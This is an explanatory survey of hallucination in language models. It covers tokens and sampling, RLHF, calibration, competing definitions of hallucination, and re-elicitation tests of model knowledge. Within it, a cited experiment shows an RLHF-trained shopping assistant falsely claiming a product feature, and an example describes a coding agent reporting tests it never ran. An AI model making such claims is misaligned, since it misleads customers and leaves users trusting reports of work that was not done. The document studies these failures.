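# Hallucination in language models: unsupported answers, defended errors, and gaps between what models and labelers know

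## How a language model is trained to answer questions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When a user types a question, the model writes an answer one short piece at a time, and the answer is often right. Sometimes, though, the model states something false or unsupported in the same tone it uses for facts. Researchers call this hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

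Understanding where such answers come from requires knowing how a model produces text and how developers train it. This section follows one invented question through that process: in what year did the Ostrey Button Museum, a small museum in a small town, open? The correct answer is 1974.

### Tokens and sampling

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. These numbers sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and all the earlier tokens:

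p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the text so far is "The Ostrey Button Museum opened in" and, for simplicity, that a year is a single token. The first column of numbers below is the model's distribution, and the other two show how a setting called temperature changes it.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 40% | 53% | 33% |
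| 1974 (correct) | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| 1968 | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| 1981 | 10% | 3% | 16% |

Some rule has to pick one token. Greedy choice takes the most probable one, which here is 1972, so it gives the same wrong year every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and at temperature 1 it gives the correct year in about 30 runs out of 100. The temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. A low temperature makes the answer more consistent, but more accurate only if the most probable token is correct.

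The program then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes its next distribution from the longer text. Nothing in the text shows that "1972" had a probability of 40% or that "1974" had 30%, and the likely continuations are now those that fit a museum opened in 1972. In ordinary generation the model cannot erase a token, so it can only correct an error later in the text.

### Pretraining

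A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Developers set most of them in pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented this process in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, releasing the data and intermediate versions of their models along with the finished ones. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and academic papers, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and finally on long documents.

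At each position in the text, the training software looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text reads "opened in 1974" and the model gave 1974 a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.2; at 0.6 it would be about 0.5. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

Pretraining text contains many sentences in which "the museum opened in" is followed by a year, so the model learns well that a year belongs there. The Ostrey museum may appear on one page, on none, or on a page that gives the wrong date. The model still has to assign probability to some continuation, and plausible years are the most likely ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, even a model fitted to error-free text will generate errors.

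What a model retains from training is loosely called knowledge stored in the weights. It differs from information in the prompt, such as a museum leaflet that the user pastes in above the question. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" for tests in which the model gets only the question. Its experiments used models of up to about 11 billion parameters (another word for weights). *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows how far the two sources of information can be separated. The researchers trained models on anonymized text so that they would retain few facts. On one test set, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained the ordinary way answered 34.7% of closed-book questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for its counterpart trained on anonymized text. The anonymized training also improved the match between confidence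 and accuracy when the models were given a passage to answer from. The word "knowledge" is used here only for convenience, since determining what a model knows requires separate tests.

### Imitating demonstrations

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

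The first part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write example answers, called demonstrations, and the model learns to reproduce them. Researchers also call this behavior cloning, a term from robotics and control. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it usually counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. Later sets are far bigger and often come from other models. Lambert puts the Tülu 3 set at around a million examples, most of them machine-written.

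A labeler given the Ostrey question looks the museum up and writes the correct answer, "It opened in 1974." The model had assigned that year a probability of only 30%, but the training step pushes it to state 1974 without hedging. The model may learn the date, and it may also learn to give a definite year whenever it is asked about an obscure museum, even one whose date it never saw. Conversely, if a labeler finds nothing and writes "I don't know," a model that had the answer may learn to withhold it.

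### Ranking answers and training on the rankings

Labelers can compare answers faster than they can write good ones, so in the next stage they rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. These rankings are called preference data. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. Their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

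Rankings cover only the answers that labelers saw. To score new answers, developers train a reward model, which is usually a language model modified to output a single number. They train it so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings it was trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time. It had 6 billion parameters, while the largest model whose answers it scored had 175 billion.

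In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike training on demonstrations, which teaches token by token, reinforcement learning scores the complete answer and also teaches the model what to avoid.

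For the museum question, a labeler might see these four answers:

- "1974."
- "I don't know."
- "It opened in 1968."
- "The museum opened in 1972 in a former button factory, and volunteers still run it today."

If the labeler cannot find the date, the last answer may well look best, because it is specific and complete. Lambert notes that people often prefer longer answers to terse ones, partly because a long answer can seem thorough on a quick reading. The reward model learns whatever patterns these choices share. It later scores answers about other museums without looking anything up, so it can give a confident invention a high score. Labelers' choices also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

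RLHF can still make a model more truthful overall. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, made up information on 21% of tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

### Calibration and abstention

The spread of guesses in the table above is informative, and a good model should be calibrated, meaning that the percentages it gives its guesses match how often they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, that a fraction p of the answers a model gives with confidence p are correct. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't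 show which answers are wrong. A wrong answer about Ostrey at 40% confidence is consistent with good calibration if the model is right about 40% of the time on questions where it is that confident.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is computed by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 100 answers and gets 70 right, and is 50% confident on another 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

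Base models do well on this measure, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining should have this effect. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence on those questions would lower its loss, and a long pretraining run should already have made such an easy improvement. They tested this by drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Over more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including small ones. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one family, the version trained on demonstrations stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version then trained on preferences (by a method that skips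 the reward model) did not. That comparison covers only one family, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies that also found worse calibration after post-training, which includes all the stages that follow pretraining.

Good calibration inside the model does not by itself help the person asking, who sees the answer "1972" but not the 40% probability the model gave it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore distinguish between a model's token probabilities, the confidence it states in words, and the hedges and refusals in its replies, since any one of these can be accurate while another is not. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families.

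The simplest way for a model to express doubt is to abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know." *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, treats it as a spectrum that includes partial cases such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be 1972," and also counts refusals to give harmful information. Only abstention for lack of knowledge concerns hallucination. Under the grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests for abstention, a reply is not an abstention if it answers the question as written without enough caveats or signs of uncertainty.

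### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that researchers first improved a model's results by prompting it to think step by step, and that developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to do this by default. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3, called Think, to write such steps, and another, called Instruct, to answer directly.

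Much of this training replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, and a program awards a point if the final answer matches. That suits mathematics and code. For the museum question, the check gives 1 for "1974" and 0 for everything else, including "1972" and "I don't know". The model therefore has a chance of earning a point only if it names a year.

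Written steps can help with the Ostrey question if the model uses them to recall related facts, notice that its candidate years disagree, or call a search tool that adds a document to the prompt. But the model cannot work out the founding year of a button museum by deduction alone. The steps also become part of the text from which the model computes its final answer, so a "1972" written early in the reasoning can affect that answer.

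Whether that "1972" counts as a hallucination depends on what the answer should have been based on and whether the model expressed any doubt. After giving the year, the model may go on to invent founders, a building and an opening ceremony to match it. Demonstrations, rankings and automatic checks can each teach a model to name a year when it has only a range of guesses.

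## What makes a statement a hallucination

When a model answers "1972" to the question about the Ostrey Button Museum, the answer is false, unsupported, and stated without doubt. Definitions of hallucination differ over which of these three features a statement must have. Merriam-Webster's 2023 dictionary entry, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes, defines it as a plausible but "false or misleading" response. Some other definitions count certain true statements as hallucinations, and others may exclude some confident falsehoods. Two teams using different definitions can therefore test the same model on the same questions and report very different rates.

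### Summaries that go beyond their source

In language research, the term first became important for programs that summarize or translate. These programs work from a source text, so a reader can check each claim against it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if any part of it had no support in the source document. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count as hallucinations.

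They divided hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one news article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative primary for the London mayoral election and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor." An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document. Another system's summary of the same article dated the election to 2016, a year the article never mentions.

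That year was correct. Maynez and colleagues called such additions factual hallucinations and considered them acceptable if they improved the summary. The researchers took 500 BBC articles and asked three trained annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries by four systems. The annotators also marked the sentence that a BBC journalist had written to introduce each article. Between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination, and so did 77% of the journalists' sentences. The journalists were presumably using background knowledge rather than inventing things, but a definition based only on the source counts both as hallucination. To separate the two, the researchers checked the systems' extrinsic hallucinations against Wikipedia and Google, and found that more than 90% were wrong. Accepting the true additions raised the best system's share of acceptable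 summaries only from 26.9% to 34.7%.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to dialogue, translation and other tasks. They defined hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and slightly revised the division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the source gives 2019. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination. They also distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Earlier papers had sometimes used the two terms interchangeably.

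How much an unfaithful addition matters depends on the task. Ji and colleagues found little tolerance for such additions in summarization and more in open-ended conversation, where a reply should also be engaging. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) described true additions as usually beneficial in dialogue and false ones as harmful. Oddly, the source-based definition also led Ji and colleagues to count it as hallucination when a model reproduces someone's real e-mail address from its training data, because the address is not in the source.

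### Chatbots without a source

Because a chatbot often has only a question to work from, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed two main categories of hallucination. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. In one of the survey's examples, a model claims that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger," an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the model's own earlier statements. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it says that the Nile rises in mountain ranges when the passage says it rises in the Great Lakes region.

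The categories can overlap, since *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness hallucinations without regard to truth and factuality hallucinations without regard to the input. Huang and colleagues' scheme is also very wide. They include a model that was asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead answered that the capital is Paris, which is true but ignores the instructions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, still uses the scheme.

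In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) objected that this definition merges hallucination with factual error. They count an answer as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Games in Paris, where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so they class it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. If a user instead supplies a document that wrongly places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where the document says they took place, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games were in Paris. Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because they have different remedies. A model that abstains more often will hallucinate less without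 knowing anything more, whereas supplying it with documents adds knowledge.

This proposal gave "extrinsic" a second meaning. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, while Bang and colleagues use the term for one that is inconsistent with the training data. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

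Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define hallucination more strictly, as confident incorrectness. By "confident" they mean that the response doesn't explicitly express uncertainty, regardless of the model's internal probabilities. They require confidence because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so sounding plausible is no longer a useful distinction, and because an unhedged error gives the reader no cue to check it. Their definition is still a proposal for reform, since only 35% of the papers in their audit defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

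### Truth and grounding

A statement is grounded if it has an identifiable basis, such as a supplied document, a tool result, or the model's knowledge. Four answers about the Ostrey museum show that a statement can be grounded but false, or true but ungrounded.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The user pastes in a leaflet that gives the year as 1974, and the model answers "1974." | The model has only a spread of guesses, and sampling happens to produce "1974." |
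| **False** | The leaflet misprints the year as 1947, and the model answers "1947." | The model has only a spread of guesses, and sampling produces "1972." |

Hardly anyone would call the true answer from the leaflet a hallucination, and under most definitions for chatbots, an unhedged "1972" is one. The disputes are over the lucky guess and the misprint.

A statement can become true while its grounding stays the same. The software developer Simon Willison recounts how ChatGPT wrongly described Soundslice, a sheet-music service, as able to import guitar tablature typed as plain text. So many users tried this that the company built the feature, which made the claim correct even though ChatGPT had invented it.

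### Hard cases

The next table applies four of the definitions to seven cases. Some verdicts come from the papers, and the rest follow from their wording. "Not covered" means there is no source text to compare the answer with.

| Case | Unfaithful to the source (Ji and colleagues) | False or unfaithful (Huang and colleagues) | Inconsistent with training data or input (Bang and colleagues) | Confidently incorrect (Kim and colleagues) |
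|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Not covered | No | Yes, if the training data lack the fact | No |
| Faithful summary of a false document | No | Yes, as a factual error | No | Depends on the answer key |
| Out-of-date fact | Not covered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong answer with a hedge | Not covered | Yes | Yes, if the training data do not support it | No |
| Arithmetic slip | Arguably | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
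| Invented citation | Not covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent reports a test it never ran | Yes, if its log is the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If hallucination is defined only by whether a statement is true, the lucky guesses, about 30 runs out of 100, count as sound answers. A correct guess does no harm, which is a reason to accept it, but the same procedure gives a wrong year in the other 70 or so runs.

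Search tools often retrieve false documents. In December 2024, Willison searched Google for "encanto 2" and got an AI-written overview of a film sequel that does not exist, with a plot and a release date taken from a fan site for imaginary films. Willison called it a hallucination, and some readers objected that the model had correctly summarized what it was given. Willison agreed, but blamed the search system as a whole for making untrue statements about the world. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) likewise applies the term to a Google overview that repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Whether such an answer is a hallucination depends on what the user asked. A summary of a web page should include the page's claims, even false ones, but an answer about whether a film exists should be correct about the film.

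Bang and colleagues compare a model's answer with its training data, so an out-of-date answer need not count as a hallucination. This is a fair way to judge a model, but outsiders can rarely inspect the data. Bang and colleagues draw their own test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that, for several popular question sets, nobody has established that the answers are in the pretraining data. Bang and colleagues also do not count a statement as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it, so a model can repeat a myth from that data without hallucinating under their definition.

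If hedged errors don't count as hallucinations, a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by making it hedge everything. But Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) observe in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that a definition that ignores hedging gives the same label to an error that a reader notices and discounts and to one that the reader acts on. A hedge is useful only if it is attached to the doubtful claim. A standing notice that "AI may make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it gives readers no reason to check one answer more than another.

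Some definitions of hallucination include errors in arithmetic and counting, even though these involve no missing fact. Huang and colleagues describe a model that correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3, which they class as a logical inconsistency, a type of faithfulness hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got "2" or "3" in ten trials, although there is only one. They treat this as an intrinsic hallucination because the prompt itself contains the answer, and they note that searching for documents may not help with such miscalculations. A definition that includes these errors therefore covers failures that need very different remedies.

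Invented citations cause less disagreement. A court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained nonexistent cases, and Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving hallucinated material grew from 116 cases to 168 in under six weeks in mid-2025. Such a citation is false because the case does not exist, even if the legal point is sound. Similarly, a quotation is false if the person never said the words, even if it summarizes their views fairly. In 2026 The New York Times corrected an article that had quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre, because an AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation.

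An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as running code, and then reports on them. OpenAI's safety report on its Deep research tool, which Willison quotes, says that testers saw the model hallucinate access to tools in its written reasoning. Suppose a coding agent writes "I ran the tests and they all pass," but its log has no record of a test run. The log is enough to show that the statement is false. If the agent writes only "All tests pass," and the tests would pass if run, the statement is true, so a definition based on confident error does not count it. But the user will probably release the software without testing it, believing that the agent already has. This is a good reason to count unsupported statements as well as false ones.

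Maynez and colleagues wrote that open-ended tasks such as storytelling require a model to hallucinate, so in their usage a hallucination is not necessarily an error. Kalai and colleagues say that models should not output confident falsehoods, except in fiction. Fiction needs no exception if a hallucination has to be a statement presented as fact, because a button museum in a requested story is not presented as real.

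### Lying, bullshit and plain error

Lying is usually defined as stating something one believes to be false in order to deceive someone. The Ostrey example can be explained without such a belief or intent, because the model gives 1972 a higher probability than any other year and picks a token in the ordinary way. Shao lists the absence of intent as one difference between AI hallucinations and human misinformation. The example would be much closer to lying if the model's internal probabilities strongly favored 1974 and it still answered "1972" because that answer earned a reward.

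The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or the liar's own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may do neither but hides what the speech is for. The post discusses a 2024 paper of the same name, in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense because the program is built to produce text that looks like truthful assertion and cannot itself care about truth. They call bullshit "soft" if the speaker is only indifferent to truth and "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims.

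Others disagree about whose indifference is at issue. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, report that Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu locate it in the intentions of the designers, on the grounds that a language model has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues prefer to treat the model as an agent with an "effective belief" and an "effective intent," which makes indifference measurable. They estimate the probability p that a model gives to a statement by asking it a multiple-choice question, and record whether the model claims in its reply that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

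BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it affirms the two likely ones and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it does the reverse, r is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01. This is the pattern of a systematic liar, whose claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it affirms the statements at 0.9 and 0.2 and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1, since its claims have nothing to do with its beliefs.

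Liang and colleagues applied the index to simulated shopping conversations in which a customer wants a certain feature. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it doesn't, or not told either way. They compared Llama-3-8b before RLHF with a version trained by RLHF to satisfy users immediately. When the assistant wasn't told whether the product had the feature, the share of replies claiming that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistant was told that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. The model's estimated beliefs did not become correspondingly less accurate, so the researchers conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

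The claims made without information are hallucinations in the sense of unsupported assertion. The claims made against the information are also unfaithful, and closer to deception. But the experiment tested small models rewarded for pleasing customers, and InstructGPT, trained by RLHF with different instructions to its labelers, became more truthful overall. The measure of belief is also indirect, since it comes from a multiple-choice question, which a model may answer differently from a customer's question for reasons other than indifference.

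Bullshit and hallucination overlap but are not the same. In their introduction, Liang and colleagues describe hallucination as one form of bullshit, but their index separates hallucinations that follow a mistaken belief, which they call honest mistakes, from those the model produces without regard to what it believes. Bullshit can also be true and well supported. A financial assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks misleads the customer without hallucinating.

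Error is the broadest of these categories. Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, which excludes errors such as spelling mistakes. Some people would also exclude ordinary factual mix-ups. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) separates invented institutions and mechanisms from errors like naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, though he counts both as hallucinations. He is interested in how to detect them. Software that compares the meanings of sentences may detect an invention that strays from the topic, but "Sydney" fits the question about as well as "Canberra" does.

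### The dispute over the word

Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, thinks the term "hallucination" has become "nearly worthless." He says it originally described a strange behavior in which models made things up with no basis in any known source, and people then began applying it to every error and imperfect summary. Recent surveys support this. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. Müller and colleagues cite a review of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and a study of 103 publications and 171 practitioners that found a gap between researchers' definitions and what users experience.

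A separate objection is that the word suggests perception. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a corresponding stimulus, but a language model answering a typed question does not perceive what it describes. Hicks and colleagues argue that the metaphor wrongly presents a program indifferent to truth as one that misperceives the world, and that such descriptions influence how policymakers and the public understand the technology. Ji and colleagues defend the analogy because hallucinated text, like a hallucination, is hard to tell from the real thing. Computer vision researchers had earlier used the word favorably, for deliberately filling in plausible detail in low-resolution images.

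"Hallucination" mostly refers to false dates, citations and claims about the world, which don't involve seeing anything. Occasionally the perceptual sense fits well. When Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini a document with one blank white page and one blank black page, the model described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a cat.

The alternative terms also have problems. In a survey cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication," which can suggest deliberate forgery. Others favor "confabulation," a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap without intent to deceive, but Kim and colleagues use it for only one type of hallucination. "Bullshit" excludes honest mistakes and includes true but misleading statements. The reasons for keeping "hallucination" are therefore mostly practical. It already appears in dictionaries, court databases and a large research literature,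 and a new word would also need a definition.

### The working definition

From here on, a hallucination is a statement presented as fact, with no sign of doubt, that is false or unsupported by what it should be based on. The term applies to individual statements rather than whole replies, so a biography with twenty claims may contain three hallucinations.

Under this definition, the lucky guess and the agent's unsupported "All tests pass" are hallucinations, but fiction and hedged errors are not. Arithmetic slips and out-of-date facts stated without hedging also count, because they are false. Whether repeating the misprinted leaflet's date is a hallucination depends on the question. "The leaflet gives 1947" is a correct report, but "The museum opened in 1947" is a hallucination even though the leaflet supports it. Answering "Paris" instead of translating is a failure to follow instructions,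 not a hallucination.

This definition is open to Caulfield's complaint because it covers most confident factual mistakes, whatever their cause. A user who reads "1972" usually cannot tell whether the model misremembered the year, copied it from a bad page or had no information at all, and is misled in each case. But anyone trying to fix the model needs to know the cause, which depends on what the model knows when it answers without a document or a tool.

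## What it means for a model to know something

A model can answer a question without knowing the answer. It may say "1972" when asked about the Ostrey Button Museum despite having no information about the museum, or it may change its answer to "1974" when the question is reworded. This distinction matters for two explanations of hallucination. Snowballing, in which a model backs up an early mistake with further false claims, is most puzzling if the model would get those claims right when asked about them separately. Knowledge mismatch, in which the people who write or rank training answers know more or less than the model does, assumes that researchers can establish what the model knows. Researchers can't read a list of facts off a model's weights, so they infer knowledge from repeated answers, token probabilities or activity inside the network. These methods can give different results for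 the same fact.

### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues propose testing a model's knowledge by asking it again when it answers a question wrongly, using a paraphrase, a different instruction about the answer's format, or a different sampling setting. The new prompt must not contain a hint, and the model's weights stay the same. If any attempt produces the correct answer, they count the knowledge as accessible.

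They call this re-elicitation and use it to label each question that the model did not answer correctly the first time. Let c stand for any of the prompts tried, including the original one:

- Semantic illusion: correct(c) = 1 for at least one c.
- Expressed uncertainty: correct(c) = 0 for every c, and uncertain(c) = 1 for at least one c.
- Confabulation: correct(c) = 0 and uncertain(c) = 0 for every c.

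Suppose the model first answers "1972," and ten rewordings of the question then produce eight wrong years and the correct year, 1974, twice. The error counts as a semantic illusion. If all ten rewordings produced wrong years, it would be a confabulation. If nine produced wrong years and one produced "I don't know," it would be expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. That classification is odd, because the user who asked in the original wording still got a confident "1972." The labels describe how a model handles a question across many prompts, which can differ from what any one user saw.

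The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two," even though they know the ark was Noah's.

### How many paraphrases are enough

Kim and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using two collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without supplying any documents. They asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with three different instructions to give a short answer and five sampling settings. When they drew smaller sets from the 30 paraphrases, the labels stabilized at about ten, where agreement with the labels from the full set reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Across sampling settings, Llama gave identically worded answers only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. For routine use, Kim and colleagues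 recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

Ten paraphrases give a stable label, but an eleventh could still draw out the right answer. Adding prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper bound on the share of facts the model cannot access.

Lucky guesses can make a model appear to know more than it does. In the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Kim and colleagues checked whether the successful paraphrases had given the answer away by comparing the probability of the correct answer under each paraphrase with its probability under the original question. They found almost no difference on average, so hints are an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have guessed right. If it gives 1974 a probability of 30%, the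 chance that at least one of ten independent samples gives that year is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, even though the model is only guessing among several years. Greedy decoding reduces the problem, because a paraphrase then has to make 1974 the most probable year. Still, one correct answer shows only that the model can produce the fact. If some semantic illusions are lucky guesses, the share of confabulations understates how many facts the model doesn't know in the ordinary sense.

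The labels also depend heavily on whether any prompt asks the model to admit uncertainty. Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three asking for a short answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one allowing "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

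The drop from 36% to 4% doesn't mean the models knew more, because the share of questions they never answered correctly (the sum of the first and last columns) fell only from 38% to 36%.

### Which errors existing methods can fix

The distinction is useful if the two kinds of hallucination need different remedies. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. Methods based on estimating the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected more of the confabulations, about 20%. They still corrected a larger share of the semantic illusions, perhaps because the material they added often lacked the fact the model was missing.

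This result may look circular, since a confabulation is defined as an error that survives rewording. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that use the model's internal activity instead of rewording. But questions that a model gets wrong in dozens of attempts are also harder, so almost any method would probably show some gap.

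The evidence on detection is weaker. With the answer-only labels, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed similar shares of confabulations (34%) and semantic illusions (36%). They missed half of the few confabulations that remained once the model could say "I don't know," though results varied widely between methods. Detectors that use the model's internal activity did best on confabulations, and those that check the text for hedging did worst.

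The detectors also gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty. This is a failure under Kim and colleagues' definition. But each detector scored the model's reply to the original question. If that reply was a confident "1972" and the model expressed doubt only under another prompt, flagging it was correct.

Few earlier studies had separated these cases. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. They traced 31 of the papers through to the proposed remedy. Of all 91 papers, 15% called for new knowledge, and 11% did so without testing whether a different prompt would remove the error. In a survey of 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but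 only 4 had done so in their own work. When asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it.

### The other meaning of "confabulation"

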